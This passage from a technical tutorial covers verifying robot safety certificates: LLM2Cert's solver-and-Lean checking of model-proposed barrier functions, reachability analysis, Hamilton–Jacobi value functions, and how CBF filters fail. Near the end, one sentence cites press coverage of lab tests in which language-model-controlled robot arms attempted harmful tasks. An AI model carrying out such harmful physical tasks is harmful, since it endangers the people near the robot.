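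5. Each solver has 30 seconds. Unsat settles the obligation, and a confirmed counterexample rejects the candidate. After delta-sat or a timeout, the obligation goes to Lean.
6. The model gets up to six rounds and 15 minutes to prove the obligation in Lean.

In the last step, the model writes only the proof that comes after ":=" and any separate helper lemmas. The program rejects any answer that contains "sorry", a new axiom or an import. Once a proof compiles, the program uses Lean to list the axioms it depends on, and accepts the proof only if it uses none beyond Lean's three standard ones. To claim that an obligation is false, the model must supply a counterexample in exact fractions, which the program checks before accepting the claim.

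Each system is limited to five candidates and 40 minutes. Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean that the conditions on a certificate imply safety or stability, and this one proof covers all systems. Errors could still come from the software that translates a problem into Lean. If it reversed a sign, the kernel would accept correct proofs of the wrong theorem.

### One system, four obligations

Cao and colleagues follow one example from start to finish, a BarrierBench system to which they added limits on the inputs:

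- x1 changes at the rate x2 + u0
- x2 changes at the rate −0.3·x1 − 0.2·(1 + cos x1)·x2 − 0.1·x1³ + u1

The state starts within 0.6 of the origin, the unsafe set is the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2), and neither input may exceed 1 in magnitude. The model proposed

B = 1 − x1² − x2², u0 = −x1/(1 + x1²), u1 = −x2/(1 + x2²)

where B ≥ 0 means safe. The claim is that the state never leaves the disc of radius 1 around the origin. It leads to four obligations.

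**The inputs stay within their limits.** Since (|x| − 1)² is never negative, |x|/(1 + x²) is at most 1/2. cvc5 returned unsat.

**B is at least 0 on the initial set.** Its smallest value there is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Z3 returned unsat.

**B is negative on the unsafe set.** The unsafe state closest to the origin is about 1.83 away, so B is at most −2.34 on that set. Z3 again returned unsat.

The obligation to show that B is rising wherever it equals 0 contains the cosine, which rules out Z3 and Yices. dReal is also ruled out because it needs a bounded domain, and the domain here is the whole plane. The only solver left, cvc5, timed out after 30 seconds, so the obligation went to Lean.

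The model's first proof cited a fact about cosines under an incomplete name. The program returned the error along with a similar fact from Lean's library, that cos x is at least 1 − x²/2. The second proof used this fact with the wrong syntax, and the third compiled. Its argument is short enough to follow by hand. By the chain rule, B changes at the rate

2x1²/(1 + x1²) + 2x2²/(1 + x2²) + (x1²/5 − 7/5)·x1·x2 + (2/5)·(1 + cos x1)·x2²

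Where B = 0, x1² + x2² = 1, and so neither square exceeds 1. The terms then have these bounds:

- Each denominator is at most 2, so the first two terms are at least x1² and x2², which add up to 1.
- The bracket in the third term lies between −1.4 and −1.2, and x1·x2 lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so this term is at least −0.7.
- The last term is never negative, because a cosine is never below −1.

The total is at least 1 − 0.7 = 3/10, which is positive as required.

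dReal could have settled this obligation without Lean if the query had included the bounds −2 ≤ x1 ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ x2 ≤ 2. These bounds exclude no counterexample, because any state with B = 0 has x1 and x2 between −1 and 1. The margin of 0.3 is so much larger than dReal's δ of 0.001 that unsat would have been the only correct answer, and with two variables dReal would probably have returned it quickly. The timeout was due at least as much to how the program wrote the query as to how hard the obligation is.

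Taheri and colleagues checked the original version of this system with a Taylor approximation, which would have been harmless for this certificate. When x1 is between −1 and 1, the approximation 1 − x1²/2 differs from the cosine by at most 1/24, so it changes the rate of B by less than 0.02, far below the margin of 0.3.

### What each part contributes

LLM2Cert verified 81 of the 105 systems. Cao and colleagues also ran it with only the solvers and with only Lean:

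| Version | Earlier systems (80) | Altered (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| SMT and Lean | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

Cao and colleagues produced the top row by counting how many of the full program's 81 successes had needed no feedback, not by running a separate version without it. Those 63 proposals had both the solvers and Lean available to check them, so the row can't be compared with the two below it, even though a single proposal without feedback seems to beat two versions that had feedback. Feedback played a part in the other 18 successes, but this doesn't show it was necessary, because some might also have succeeded with a few fresh proposals.

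The 14 new systems are the most informative, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have been trained on published certificates for the older ones. The combination verified 8 of the 14, and each tool alone verified 1.

Cao and colleagues rechecked the 81 verified certificates in different ways so that chance in the search would not affect the comparison of checkers. This time, they allowed 15 minutes per obligation for the single-tool runs. The times are averages over the systems each method verified.

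| Checker | Polynomial systems | Time | Other systems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT only | 41 of 41 | 1.65 s | 18 of 40 | 8.3 s |
| Lean only | 30 of 41 | 512 s | 34 of 40 | 638 s |
| Both, as in the full run | 41 of 41 | 2.5 s | 40 of 40 | 239 s |

The solvers were bound to do well on the 41 certificates for polynomial systems, because the test included only certificates that the full program had already verified, and it had verified those 41 without using Lean. The perfect scores are therefore less informative than the 18 out of 40 for systems with sines, exponentials or fractions, where solvers alone left more than half of the valid certificates unproved. Extra time hardly helped. The solvers verified 58 of the 81 certificates with 30 seconds per obligation and 59 with 15 minutes.

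The 81 certificates have 296 obligations, of which solvers settled 253 and Lean settled 43. Of the 43 that Lean settled, 8 had come back from the solvers as delta-sat, 13 had timed out, and 3 had no form that a solver could read. The language model had sent the other 19 straight to Lean, mostly unnecessarily. If the program had always tried the solvers first, only 26 obligations would have reached Lean, and 80 of the 81 certificates would still have passed, in slightly less time on average. Of those 26, 20 are conditions on how the certificate changes as the system moves, while conditions on the initial and unsafe sets are usually easy.

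It also follows that a "verified" certificate rests mostly on the solvers' code. The Lean kernel checked about one obligation in seven.

### How much error messages help

Cao and colleagues collected 26 obligations on which the model's first Lean proof had failed and let it try again with three amounts of information:

| What the model was told | Obligations proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the proof had failed | 1 of 26 | 874 s |
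| Lean's full error output | 17 of 26 | 491 s |
| The type and place of the error, what remained to be proved, and matching facts from the library | 21 of 26 | 407 s |

The averages count each unproved obligation as the full 900 seconds. Nearly all of the benefit comes from giving the model the error. The difference between 17 and 21 obligations could be due to chance. Still, the library search is useful in cases like the running example, where the model used a slightly wrong name for the right fact.

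### Rechecking what earlier tools had certified

Cao and colleagues also ran five earlier tools on the DynaCertBench systems those tools could handle, 51 in all. They counted how many systems each tool certified under its own conditions, then rechecked those certificates under the exact conditions.

| Tool | Systems tried | Certified under its own conditions | Stood under exact conditions | Verified by LLM2Cert |
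|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial search with Z3 | 8 | 0 | – | 8 |
| FOSSIL 2.0 | 49 | 8 | 5 | 38 |
| Neural barrier functions, checked with linear bounds | 8 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Formulas found by reinforcement learning | 7 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| SynNLF, polynomial Lyapunov functions | 8 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| At least one of the five | 51 | 19 | 11 | 40 |

Eight certificates did not pass verification. The solver returned delta-sat for four of them, three from FOSSIL and the one from reinforcement learning. The other four, all from SynNLF, failed a new sum-of-squares check. SynNLF's own check uses floating-point arithmetic and shifts the condition on the derivative by 0.0005.

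Cao and colleagues report no counterexample to any of the eight certificates, so these have not been shown to be false. Under their definitions, a delta-sat result or an inconclusive numerical result leaves a certificate unresolved.

A delta-sat result was always likely for the reinforcement-learning certificate. The tool that produced it excludes a ball of radius 0.05 around the origin when it looks for Lyapunov functions. The exact condition includes that ball, and near the origin the relaxed query has a solution for every Lyapunov function, valid or not. The same may apply to some of FOSSIL's three certificates, since FOSSIL's published Lyapunov example excludes a ball of radius 0.01. The precision δ could also matter, because a larger δ makes delta-sat more likely. FOSSIL runs dReal with δ = 0.00001, while LLM2Cert's setting is 0.001. If the recheck used the larger value, that setting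 alone made it stricter than FOSSIL's own check.

The recheck also gave the earlier tools' certificates fewer chances to pass than LLM2Cert's own, because it ran the same type of solver on them again but did not attempt a Lean proof. With solvers alone, only 59 of LLM2Cert's 81 certificates would have passed. Running the Lean prover on the eight would take little effort and would show whether the functions are wrong or merely unproved.

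The recheck does show that "certified" may not mean the same thing in different papers. Someone who needs a robot to come to rest within a centimetre of a target can use a certificate that excludes a small ball around it, but comparing success rates requires putting every tool under the same conditions first. The comparison also favours LLM2Cert less than the totals suggest, because LLM2Cert left unresolved two of the 19 systems that earlier tools certified.

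### The 24 systems left over

Cao and colleagues list the last thing that happened in each unsuccessful run:

| Last event | Systems |
|---|---|
| The model or the whole run ran out of time during a Lean proof | 10 |
| No readable candidate before the deadline | 6 |
| Invalid Lean output | 3 |
| Lean took too long to check a proof or helper lemma | 3 |
| The model provider's rate limit | 1 |
| The model gave up on the proof | 1 |

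Most of these events resulted from time limits or software problems and are weak evidence about whether a certificate is valid. In three runs the program had also confirmed a violation of another obligation, so those candidates were wrong. In the rest, the certificate may have been valid, and a faster model or a longer deadline might have settled the question.

For at least one system in the benchmark, however, more time would not help, because no B can meet the strict condition. In this system, taken from Sogokon and colleagues, x1 changes at the rate x2 and x2 at the rate x1. Both start at 0 or below, and the unsafe set is x1 > 0. The system is safe because neither variable can rise from there. But the origin belongs to the initial set, so B must be at least 0 there, and B must be negative at unsafe states arbitrarily close to the origin. Since B is continuous, it must equal 0 at the origin.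 The strict condition then requires B to be rising at that point, but the system is at rest there, so B can't change.

No function meets these conditions, so if all of LLM2Cert's proofs are correct, this system must be one of the 24. The problem is the same as the parked robot's, except that no other candidate would work here. Sogokon and colleagues proved the system safe with a different type of certificate, which uses several functions together.

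## Enclosing every possible motion with reachability analysis

Some safe systems have no barrier certificate, and a language model may fail to find one that exists. Forward reachability analysis works without one. A program starts from the set of states the robot may be in, computes a set that contains every state the robot can reach, and checks whether that set overlaps the unsafe set.

### Pushing a box forward in time

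Suppose the sensors place the shelf robot at d between 2.9 and 3.1 m, with v between 2.0 and 2.2 m/s, and it brakes fully. The simplest way to represent this set of states is a box, which is a range for each variable. After 0.1 s the box has moved as follows:

- Braking takes 0.2 m/s off the speed, so v is between 1.8 and 2.0.
- The speed stayed between 1.8 and 2.2 throughout, so the robot travelled between 0.18 and 0.22 m, and d is between 2.68 and 2.92.

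The program then repeats the calculation from the new box. After 11 steps the robot has stopped, whichever state in the initial box it started from, and the box has d between 1.58 and 2.20. No box touched the unsafe set, d < 0.5, so the robot is safe for all of these starting states.

The formula for stopping distance gives the exact range. The closest stop is at 2.9 − 2.2²/4 = 1.69 m and the farthest at 3.1 − 2.0²/4 = 2.10 m. The computed box is about 10 cm too large at each end because the program calculates the bounds as if the robot could keep the highest or lowest speed of each step throughout that step. Steps of 0.01 s reduce the error to about 1 cm but require 110 steps.

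Such an enclosure is an over-approximation, so if it stays clear of the unsafe set, the true reachable set does too. But it can cause false alarms. If the robot had to stay 1.6 m from the glass, full braking would be enough, but the box computed with 0.1 s steps would overlap the unsafe set. An overlap is therefore not a counterexample. The program can retry with shorter steps, split the initial box into smaller ones, or pass the case to a falsifier.

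The method also handles uncertainty in the motion. Suppose damp patches on the floor make the braking vary between 1.5 and 2 m/s². After the first step v is between 1.8 and 2.05, and the closest possible stop is at 2.9 − 2.2²/3, or about 1.29 m. This bound covers every pattern of braking within the range, including braking that changes during the stop.

The same sets can show whether a temporal-logic formula holds for every trajectory. Every trajectory has a robustness between 0.79 and 1.6 for G[0,10] (d ≥ 0.5), so all of them satisfy it. F[0,10] (d ≤ 2) can be true or false, because the robot may stop at 1.29 m or at 2.10 m.

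### Zonotopes

A box can't represent how variables depend on each other, and for some systems this makes it grow quickly. For example, a square of states may rotate about a point, as position and velocity do in an oscillation. After an eighth of a turn, the smallest upright box around the square is √2 times as wide. If the program encloses the rotated box in a new upright box after every eighth of a turn, the box is 16 times as wide after one full turn, though the true square is back where it started. Redrawing the box more often makes it grow even more. The tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) mentions this "wrapping effect" as one way errors build up over time.

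A zonotope avoids much of this growth. It consists of a centre c and several vectors g1, g2, …, which specialists call generators, and it contains every point

c + β1·g1 + β2·g2 + …, with each β between −1 and 1

The initial box for the shelf robot is a zonotope with centre (3.0, 2.1) and generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). If the motion is linear, the program only has to apply the same linear rule to the centre and the generators. After 0.1 s of full braking, the centre is (2.80, 1.90) and the generators are (0.1, 0) and (−0.01, 0.1). The second generator means that a robot moving 0.1 m/s faster is also 1 cm closer to the glass. The exact range of d is 2.80 ± 0.11, or 2.69 to 2.91.

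Uncertain braking adds a generator at every step. When there are too many generators, programs merge some of them, which enlarges the set slightly. For nonlinear motion, programs use a linear approximation and treat its error as another disturbance. The amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, according to the tutorial.

A zonotope check covers only the period it was run for. A robot that starts at d = 4 and keeps driving at 3 m/s would pass a one-second check, but it would then be 1 m from the glass and need 2.25 m to stop. One remedy is to require every plan to end with the robot at a standstill.

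### Working backwards from the unsafe set

Forward reachability checks one controller or plan from one initial set. Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability instead computes, for every state, whether the best possible inputs could keep the robot safe. It uses a function l that is negative exactly on the unsafe set. The value V of a state is the lowest l the robot will reach from there if its inputs are chosen to keep that minimum as high as possible. If V is at least 0, some sequence of inputs keeps the robot safe forever, and if V is negative, none does, so the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest set from which the robot can stay safe.

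To compute V in discrete time, a program sets V = l and then repeats the following update until V stops changing:

new V(x) = min( l(x), max over inputs u of V(next state from x under u) )

For the shelf we can take l = d − 0.5, which is the faulty candidate h1. The calculation corrects it by looking further and further ahead. At d = 2.5 and v = 3, V starts at 2. It is 0.75 when the calculation looks half a second ahead, 0 at one second, and −0.25 at one and a half seconds, when the robot has stopped. The final result is

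V = d − 0.5 − v²/4

The certificate h3 divides v² by 3, where V divides it by 4. At 3 m/s, V lets the robot get as close as 2.75 m to the glass before it must brake fully, while h3 is already 0 at 3.5 m. HJ reachability can also account for a disturbance by assuming it always takes its worst value. If full braking may deliver anything from 1.5 to 2 m/s², the result is d − 0.5 − v²/3. This is exactly h3, so h3 describes the largest possible safe set for a robot whose braking varies over that range.

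V can be used to find faulty barriers, because any state where a candidate is at least 0 but V is negative is a counterexample. For h1, one such state is d = 2.5 and v = 3. A faulty candidate can still pass this comparison. For example, d − 0.5 − 1.15v fails on its boundary above 2.3 m/s, but the comparison finds no counterexample at speeds up to 3 m/s.

A stricter test sets l equal to the candidate and repeats the calculation. On the boundary at 3 m/s, V is then about −0.12, so the robot can't stay inside the candidate's safe set from there. The calculation also repairs the candidate, because the states where the new V is at least 0 form the largest part of that set in which the robot can stay.

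V can also replace the barrier in a safety filter. The filter follows the planner's command unless it would lead to a state with negative V, in which case the filter applies the safest input instead. At d = 2.76 and v = 3, another 0.1 s of cruising would bring V to −0.29, so the filter brakes at once and the robot stops at 0.51 m. The tutorial by Wang and colleagues warns that this switching can make a robot move erratically when the planner keeps steering it towards the boundary, whereas a CBF filter corrects the command more smoothly.

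The main obstacle is the grid. Most systems have no simple formula for V, so programs store its value at points spread over the whole state space. With 101 points per variable, the example that *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) uses, and 8 bytes per value, the numbers are:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory for one copy of V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (robot and shelf) | 10,201 | 82 kB |
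| 4 | 104 million | 0.8 GB |
| 6 | 1.06 trillion | 8.5 TB |
| 14 (arm with seven joints) | about 10²⁸ | out of reach |

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at five or six variables and says even small problems take seconds to minutes. Faster hardware helps with small problems, and *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor.

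The stored values are also approximate, since an exact result would need an infinitely fine grid (*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, 2026). A V computed on a grid therefore needs a safety margin or a separate exact check before it counts as a proof.

### Checking a language model's commands

In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025), Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues had GPT-4o drive small wheeled robots directly. The prompt contained the robot's position, its distance readings and the distance to the goal. GPT-4o returned a speed and a turning rate for each of the next three to five steps.

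Nobody writes down equations of motion for this robot. The program uses 600 recorded steps of driving in an empty space instead. For each planned step, it does the following:

1. It fits a linear rule that predicts the next state from the present state and the command.
2. It finds the largest errors that this rule makes on the recorded data.
3. It pushes a zonotope through the rule and enlarges the result by those errors, by the noise, and by an allowance of L·δ/2 for each variable.

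The allowance covers states and commands between the recorded ones. L bounds how sharply the robot's response can change as the state or command changes, and δ is the greatest distance from any state and command to the nearest recorded example.

If a zonotope touches an obstacle, the program adjusts the commands until the overlap disappears. If that fails, the robot continues its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop. The robot therefore always has a safe plan, and Hafez and colleagues prove by induction that it never collides.

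This guarantee holds without a hand-written model, but only if the noise limit, L and δ are correct, the obstacles don't move, and the robot senses all of them immediately. Hafez and colleagues estimate L from the recorded data. An estimate from data recorded on a dry floor may be too low for a wet one, which would make the zonotopes too small.

The check took from 0.04 s with three obstacles and three steps to 0.22 s with five obstacles and ten steps. Planning with GPT-4o took longer because the provider's usage limits allowed at most 1.5 plans a second. The simulated TurtleBot3 never collided, and a real JetRacer car reached its goal between boxes while motion-capture cameras tracked it. The paper doesn't report how many runs this involved.

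*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to a four-legged robot with a camera and a small car without one. The language model chooses only from a short list of actions, such as "proceed" or "stop". A program with a hand-written motion model then computes zonotopes for each robot. It approves a command if the robot's zonotopes avoid the obstacles, stay inside a safe corridor and don't touch the other robot's. Each command also expires after a set time. As in any discrete-time check, the safety margin around the obstacles has to cover the motion between steps.

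### Changing the safe set during a drive

*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a person can tell a moving robot to "avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model, OWLv2, finds the area in the camera image, and the program adds it to the unsafe set. The program then recomputes V on a grid with three variables, two for position and one for heading. Starting from the previous V instead of from l saves time, because a new forbidden area usually changes V only nearby.

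In one simulated test, the update still took 3 seconds, during which a robot at its top speed of 1 m/s can travel 3 m. The new guarantee applies only after the update finishes. The robot avoided the forbidden exercise area when the instruction came 6 or 9 seconds into the drive. At 12 seconds, it was too late to avoid the area completely, and the filter could only steer the robot out as quickly as possible.

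A real LoCoBot with the filter avoided both the taped area and the physical obstacles and reached its goal in 26.2 seconds. When the planner had no information about the tape, the robot took 17.6 seconds and drove through the taped area. When the planner had that information but no filter, the robot hit an obstacle.

Santos and colleagues use hand-written equations with a limited disturbance. If a learned model replaced the equations, the guarantee would still hold as long as the model's errors stayed within that limit, but someone would have to show that they do. Better enclosures of the learned model don't remove this requirement. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a tool that computes reachable sets for neural-network models quickly enough to use in planning. These sets enclose everything the network can predict,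 but the real robot may still move in ways the network doesn't predict.

### Preparing for an emergency

Reasoning models can be too slow to consult in an emergency, so FORTRESS, the system presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), runs them during normal flight. It uses one model to find possible landing sites, which takes 5.8 seconds, and another to list dangers such as "Near Human", which takes 3.7 to 15.7 seconds. It then takes another 4 to 5 seconds to calibrate a text-embedding model, which turns descriptions into vectors, to detect when a description of nearby objects is unusually close to one of the dangers. After an alarm, checking a description takes 0.011 seconds and planning a route takes 1.28 seconds.

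The planning task resembles an HJ problem, since the drone must reach a landing site without entering a dangerous region. To save time, FORTRESS searches for a single path with a randomly growing tree and doesn't compute V. Its safety theorem encloses the motion in a tube around that path. Suppose the drone must stay a distance l from a hazard and never strays more than η from its path. The planner keeps the path's waypoints at a distance of l + η′, where η′ is a little larger than η. The straight lines between waypoints are then safe too if the waypoints are closer together than

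2·√((η′ − η)² + 2(l + η)(η′ − η))

With l = 1.5 m, η = 0.1 m and η′ = 0.15 m, this is about 0.8 m. The planner for the real drone used steps of 0.1 m.

FORTRESS assumes known dynamics. With a learned model, the theorem would still hold if η were a true upper limit on the error, but the largest error seen in a series of test flights may not be the largest possible.

The theorem also covers only hazards that FORTRESS recognizes. On data from a walking robot at a construction site, its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe descriptions, was 90% with the best embedding model and 73% and 66% with two others. Ganai and colleagues report safe landing plans in more than 90% of cases in simulated city flights. The real drone, which got its position from motion-capture cameras, landed on a garden roof and avoided a burning building and a construction site.

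### Learning the value function itself

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* describes a filter for a simulated robot arm in which a neural network replaces the grid. The network receives two camera images, the arm's position and a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle". It learns by trial and error to estimate V for a proposed movement, and the filter replaces the movement if the estimate is too low.

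The filter can't guarantee safety here, because nothing limits how far the estimate may be from the true V. In a grasping task, the filter lowered the share of runs with a collision from 76% to 46%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the robot wiped away 6% of the dirt instead of 62%. A version that received the exact positions of the objects also collided in 46% of the grasping runs, so poor vision doesn't explain all of the collisions.

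The network learned to tell objects apart. When the researchers steered the arm towards a forbidden object, the arm touched it in 26% of runs, compared with 74% for an object that the sentence didn't mention. For objects absent from training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared.

Training also required labeled failures. The researchers tested eleven vision-language models as judges, and the most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized only 56% of failures from an image. They therefore labeled failures using distances from the simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have.

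The filter took about 43 ms per decision when it switched to its own safe movement, which fits within the arm's 50 ms control cycle. The version in the main experiments looked for a safe movement close to the planned one and took about 220 ms. The simulator could be paused until the filter finished, but a real arm would have kept moving during that time.

### Choosing between reachability and a barrier

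Forward reachability suits short plans that a program can check before the robot executes them. It handles new obstacles without a new certificate, and it can verify a plan that a conservative barrier rejects, such as full braking from d = 3 and v = 3, where h3 is negative.

The forward method works badly when nobody knows the commands in advance. If the planner may send any command, the reachable set includes states where the robot has driven into the glass, so the check always fails. A CBF filter handles this case because it limits each command as it arrives.

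A barrier certificate is also better for large initial sets and unlimited time. The proof for h3 covers every start with d ≥ 4. A zonotope can't represent that initial set because zonotopes are always bounded.

HJ reachability is worth the computation when the robot has few state variables and the engineers want the largest safe set or need to find out why a candidate fails. It is impractical for a seven-joint arm, at least on a grid, but a barrier may still be feasible if the motion has a suitable structure.

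The methods also work together. If a checker cannot determine whether a barrier is valid, the robot can still follow short plans that end in a stop and that a forward reachability check has approved.

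## What happens when an invalid certificate is accepted

Suppose an engineer mistakes h1 = d − 0.5 for a valid barrier and installs it in the shelf robot's safety filter. The robot is driving down the aisle at 3 m/s, and the planner commands it to keep that speed.

### A filter with no solution

With a gain of 1, meaning α(h) = h, the filter's constraint reduces to v ≤ d − 0.5. This doesn't include the braking term a, so the filter never makes the robot brake. At 3 m/s, the constraint holds when d is at least 3.5 m, and the filter passes the planner's command unchanged. Below 3.5 m, no command can satisfy the constraint, so the quadratic program has no solution.

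The robot can still get as close as d = 2.5 if its camera detects the shelf late, or if the software ignores the failed program for a third of a second. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, explains that the controller is undefined at such a state and the safety theorem doesn't apply. The motors still need a command, so the programmer has to decide in advance what to send.

Even if the robot brakes fully, it reaches the 0.5 m line after one second and crosses it at 1 m/s, since v² = 9 − 2·2·2 = 1. Once it has stopped, the constraint is 0 ≥ 0.25, which is still false. Because the robot doesn't reverse, somebody has to move it by hand.

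If the software had braked as soon as the program failed, at 3.5 m, the robot would have stopped at 1.25 m. An emergency stop can therefore hide a useless filter, because the test drives all end safely. The emergency stop also works only for some gains. With a gain of 2, the program first fails at d = 2, where even full braking can't keep the robot from hitting the glass.

Repeating the last valid command is worse. If that command was to hold 3 m/s, the robot crosses the line two thirds of a second later without slowing down.

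Many programmers add a slack variable s, which lets the program break the constraint at a price ρ:

minimise (a − p)² + ρs² subject to −v + s ≥ −h1, s ≥ 0 and a ≤ 2

At d = 2.5 and v = 3, the solution is s = 1 and a = p, however large the penalty on s. The solver reports success and the robot carries out the planner's command p. Unless someone logs s, nothing shows that the constraint was broken.

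With h3 = d − 0.5 − v²/3, the penalty weight on slack, ρ, does matter. At the same state, the h3 constraint requires full braking, a ≥ 2. If the planner asks for no braking, the program with slack returns a braking command of only 1.6 m/s² when ρ = 1 and 1.995 m/s² when ρ = 100.

Slack is useful when a best-effort command is better than none. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) mentions robot boats that start too close together, or that wind and currents push towards each other. But as *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes, slack guarantees only that the program has a solution, not that the solution is safe. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) advises against allowing slack on any constraint that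 must hold. The filter in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) allows slack on the barrier but never on the input limits, so its commands at least stay within what the motors can do.

Another common design puts slack only on the goal of reaching the target. According to *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021), the resulting quadratic program always has a solution if h is a control barrier function. If the program has no solution, that points to a problem with the certificate, the input limits or the robot's starting state, and the software should record the failure as a warning.

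### A valid certificate on a wet floor

The function h3 is valid as long as the robot can brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. Suppose someone has just mopped the aisle, and the tyres now allow braking at only 1 m/s².

At d = 2.9 and v = 2.2, h3 is +0.79 and the filter requires braking of 0.96 m/s². Even if the robot brakes as hard as the floor allows, it needs 2.2²/2 = 2.42 m to stop and comes to rest 0.48 m from the glass, 2 cm inside the unsafe set. A barrier based on the true braking limit, d − 0.5 − v²/2, equals −0.02 at this state.

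The robot is quite likely to pass through this state. If it starts 10 m away and the planner always commands 3 m/s, the h3 filter takes it within a centimetre of d = 2.9 m at v = 2.2 m/s. On a slightly more slippery floor, which allows braking at 0.8 m/s², the robot hits the glass at 0.6 m/s on the same approach.

In the 1 m/s² case, h3 stays positive until the robot has slowed to 0.35 m/s, about a third of a second before it stops. Someone watching only h3 would see a normal approach until then.

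### What each failure looks like in the logs

| Failure | Example on the shelf robot | What the logs show | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality false in a small region | d − 0.5 − 1.15v, above 2.3 m/s | the program fails near h = 0, but only on fast approaches | an SMT solver, or samples on the boundary |
| Input limits ignored | d − 0.5 − v²/6, which needs 3 m/s² | the filter commands up to 3 and the brakes deliver 2 | input limits as a proof obligation |
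| Wrong dynamics | h3 on the wet floor | measured braking stays below commanded braking | a brake test on the real floor |
| Wrong unsafe set | the camera measures the wall behind the glass | the bumper touches something while h is positive | a second sensor or a tape measure |
| Formula too weak | F[0,10] where the engineer meant G[0,10] | the robot hits the glass in a drive with positive robustness | a forbidden drive written from the instruction alone |
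| Tolerance mistaken for proof | d − 0.5 − 0.249v² | h ends up to 9 mm below 0 after full braking | a recheck in exact arithmetic |
| Filter too slow | h3 at ten cycles a second | h turns negative between cycles and the commands alternate | a discrete-time proof, or a margin for the time step |

The 9 mm in the table would rarely matter, but readers can easily overlook a tolerance in someone else's result. Cao and colleagues rechecked 19 certificates from earlier tools, and eight did not pass under exact conditions.

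Telling these failures apart requires logging h along with the solver's status, the slack, the commanded and measured braking, the time of each cycle, and the unsafe set and formula in use at that moment. Without the last two, a misplaced shelf and a weak formula look alike, because in both cases the robot hits something while all its safety values are positive.

The solver's status alone is also an unreliable warning of collisions. Kim simulated a robot with inertia among ten round obstacles, using a barrier that does account for speed. With a gain of 1, the robot never collided in 100 trials at any of five speed limits. With a gain of 5 and a limit of 3 m/s, it collided in 82% of trials, but the optimization program failed in only 2%, so the solver reported no failure in most of the collisions.

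Kim also simulated a robot that can change its velocity instantly. It never collided, even when a crude rule about the next position replaced the barrier. A demonstration on such a robot, or on an arm modeled this way, is weak evidence that a certificate is valid for a vehicle that needs room to brake.

### Documented cases

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes a failure on a real heavy truck, similar to the one on the wet floor. The truck had to keep a safe distance from a car that brakes hard. Its barrier function h depended on the distance and both speeds. The filter kept h at or above 0 in simulation, but it failed consistently on the road. The truck's engine and brakes lagged behind the commands, and the actual acceleration differed from the commanded one by up to about 4 m/s².

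The engineers then tightened the barrier condition to

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h) + g²/ε(h)

where g measures how strongly the input affects the rate of h, and a smaller ε gives more protection. With one choice of ε, h never fell below 0.35 m in three runs. In return, the truck followed about 4.7 m farther behind than the intended 25 m. The theorem for this choice guarantees only that h stays above −4.38 m, so the better result comes from the experiment and not from the proof. With a slightly different ε, h fell to −1.27 m.

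*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024) documents a failure on a real quadrotor. The barrier limited a combination of height and vertical speed. When the vertical speed is 0, the barrier condition doesn't depend on thrust, so the filter accepts any thrust. The filter ran 60 times a second, and each accepted command stayed in force until the next cycle. The drone oscillated and left the safe set. It stayed inside when the filter used two overlapping barriers, chosen so that at least one barrier's condition always depends on thrust.

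The shelf robot has the same weakness at a standstill. If it is parked at exactly 0.5 m, the planner commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², and the filter runs ten times a second, then by the next cycle the robot is 1 cm over the line, moving at 0.2 m/s, and needs roughly another centimetre to stop. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) gives the general reason: such a filter certifies a command only for the instant at which it computes it. This is hard to avoid for bounded safe sets. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig prove that, if the inputs act in the same way at every state, a single smooth barrier always has states where the filter is inactive.

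Small violations do not always lead to a collision. *ORN-CBF* (2025) reports that a barrier's value sometimes fell slightly below 0 on a real ground robot because of model errors and sensor noise. A small buffer around the obstacles was enough to compensate for the error, and the robot completed all of its runs.

People or conventional training methods produced the barriers in all of these cases. No publicly reported accident outside a laboratory seems to have been traced to an invalid certificate from a language model. Press coverage of dangerous behaviour by robots controlled by language models, such as Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, describes laboratory tests. The lack of reported accidents is weak evidence of safety, because few working robots rely on such certificates yet and an investigator would need detailed logs to connect a collision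 to an error such as a missing v² term.

### Monitoring the assumptions

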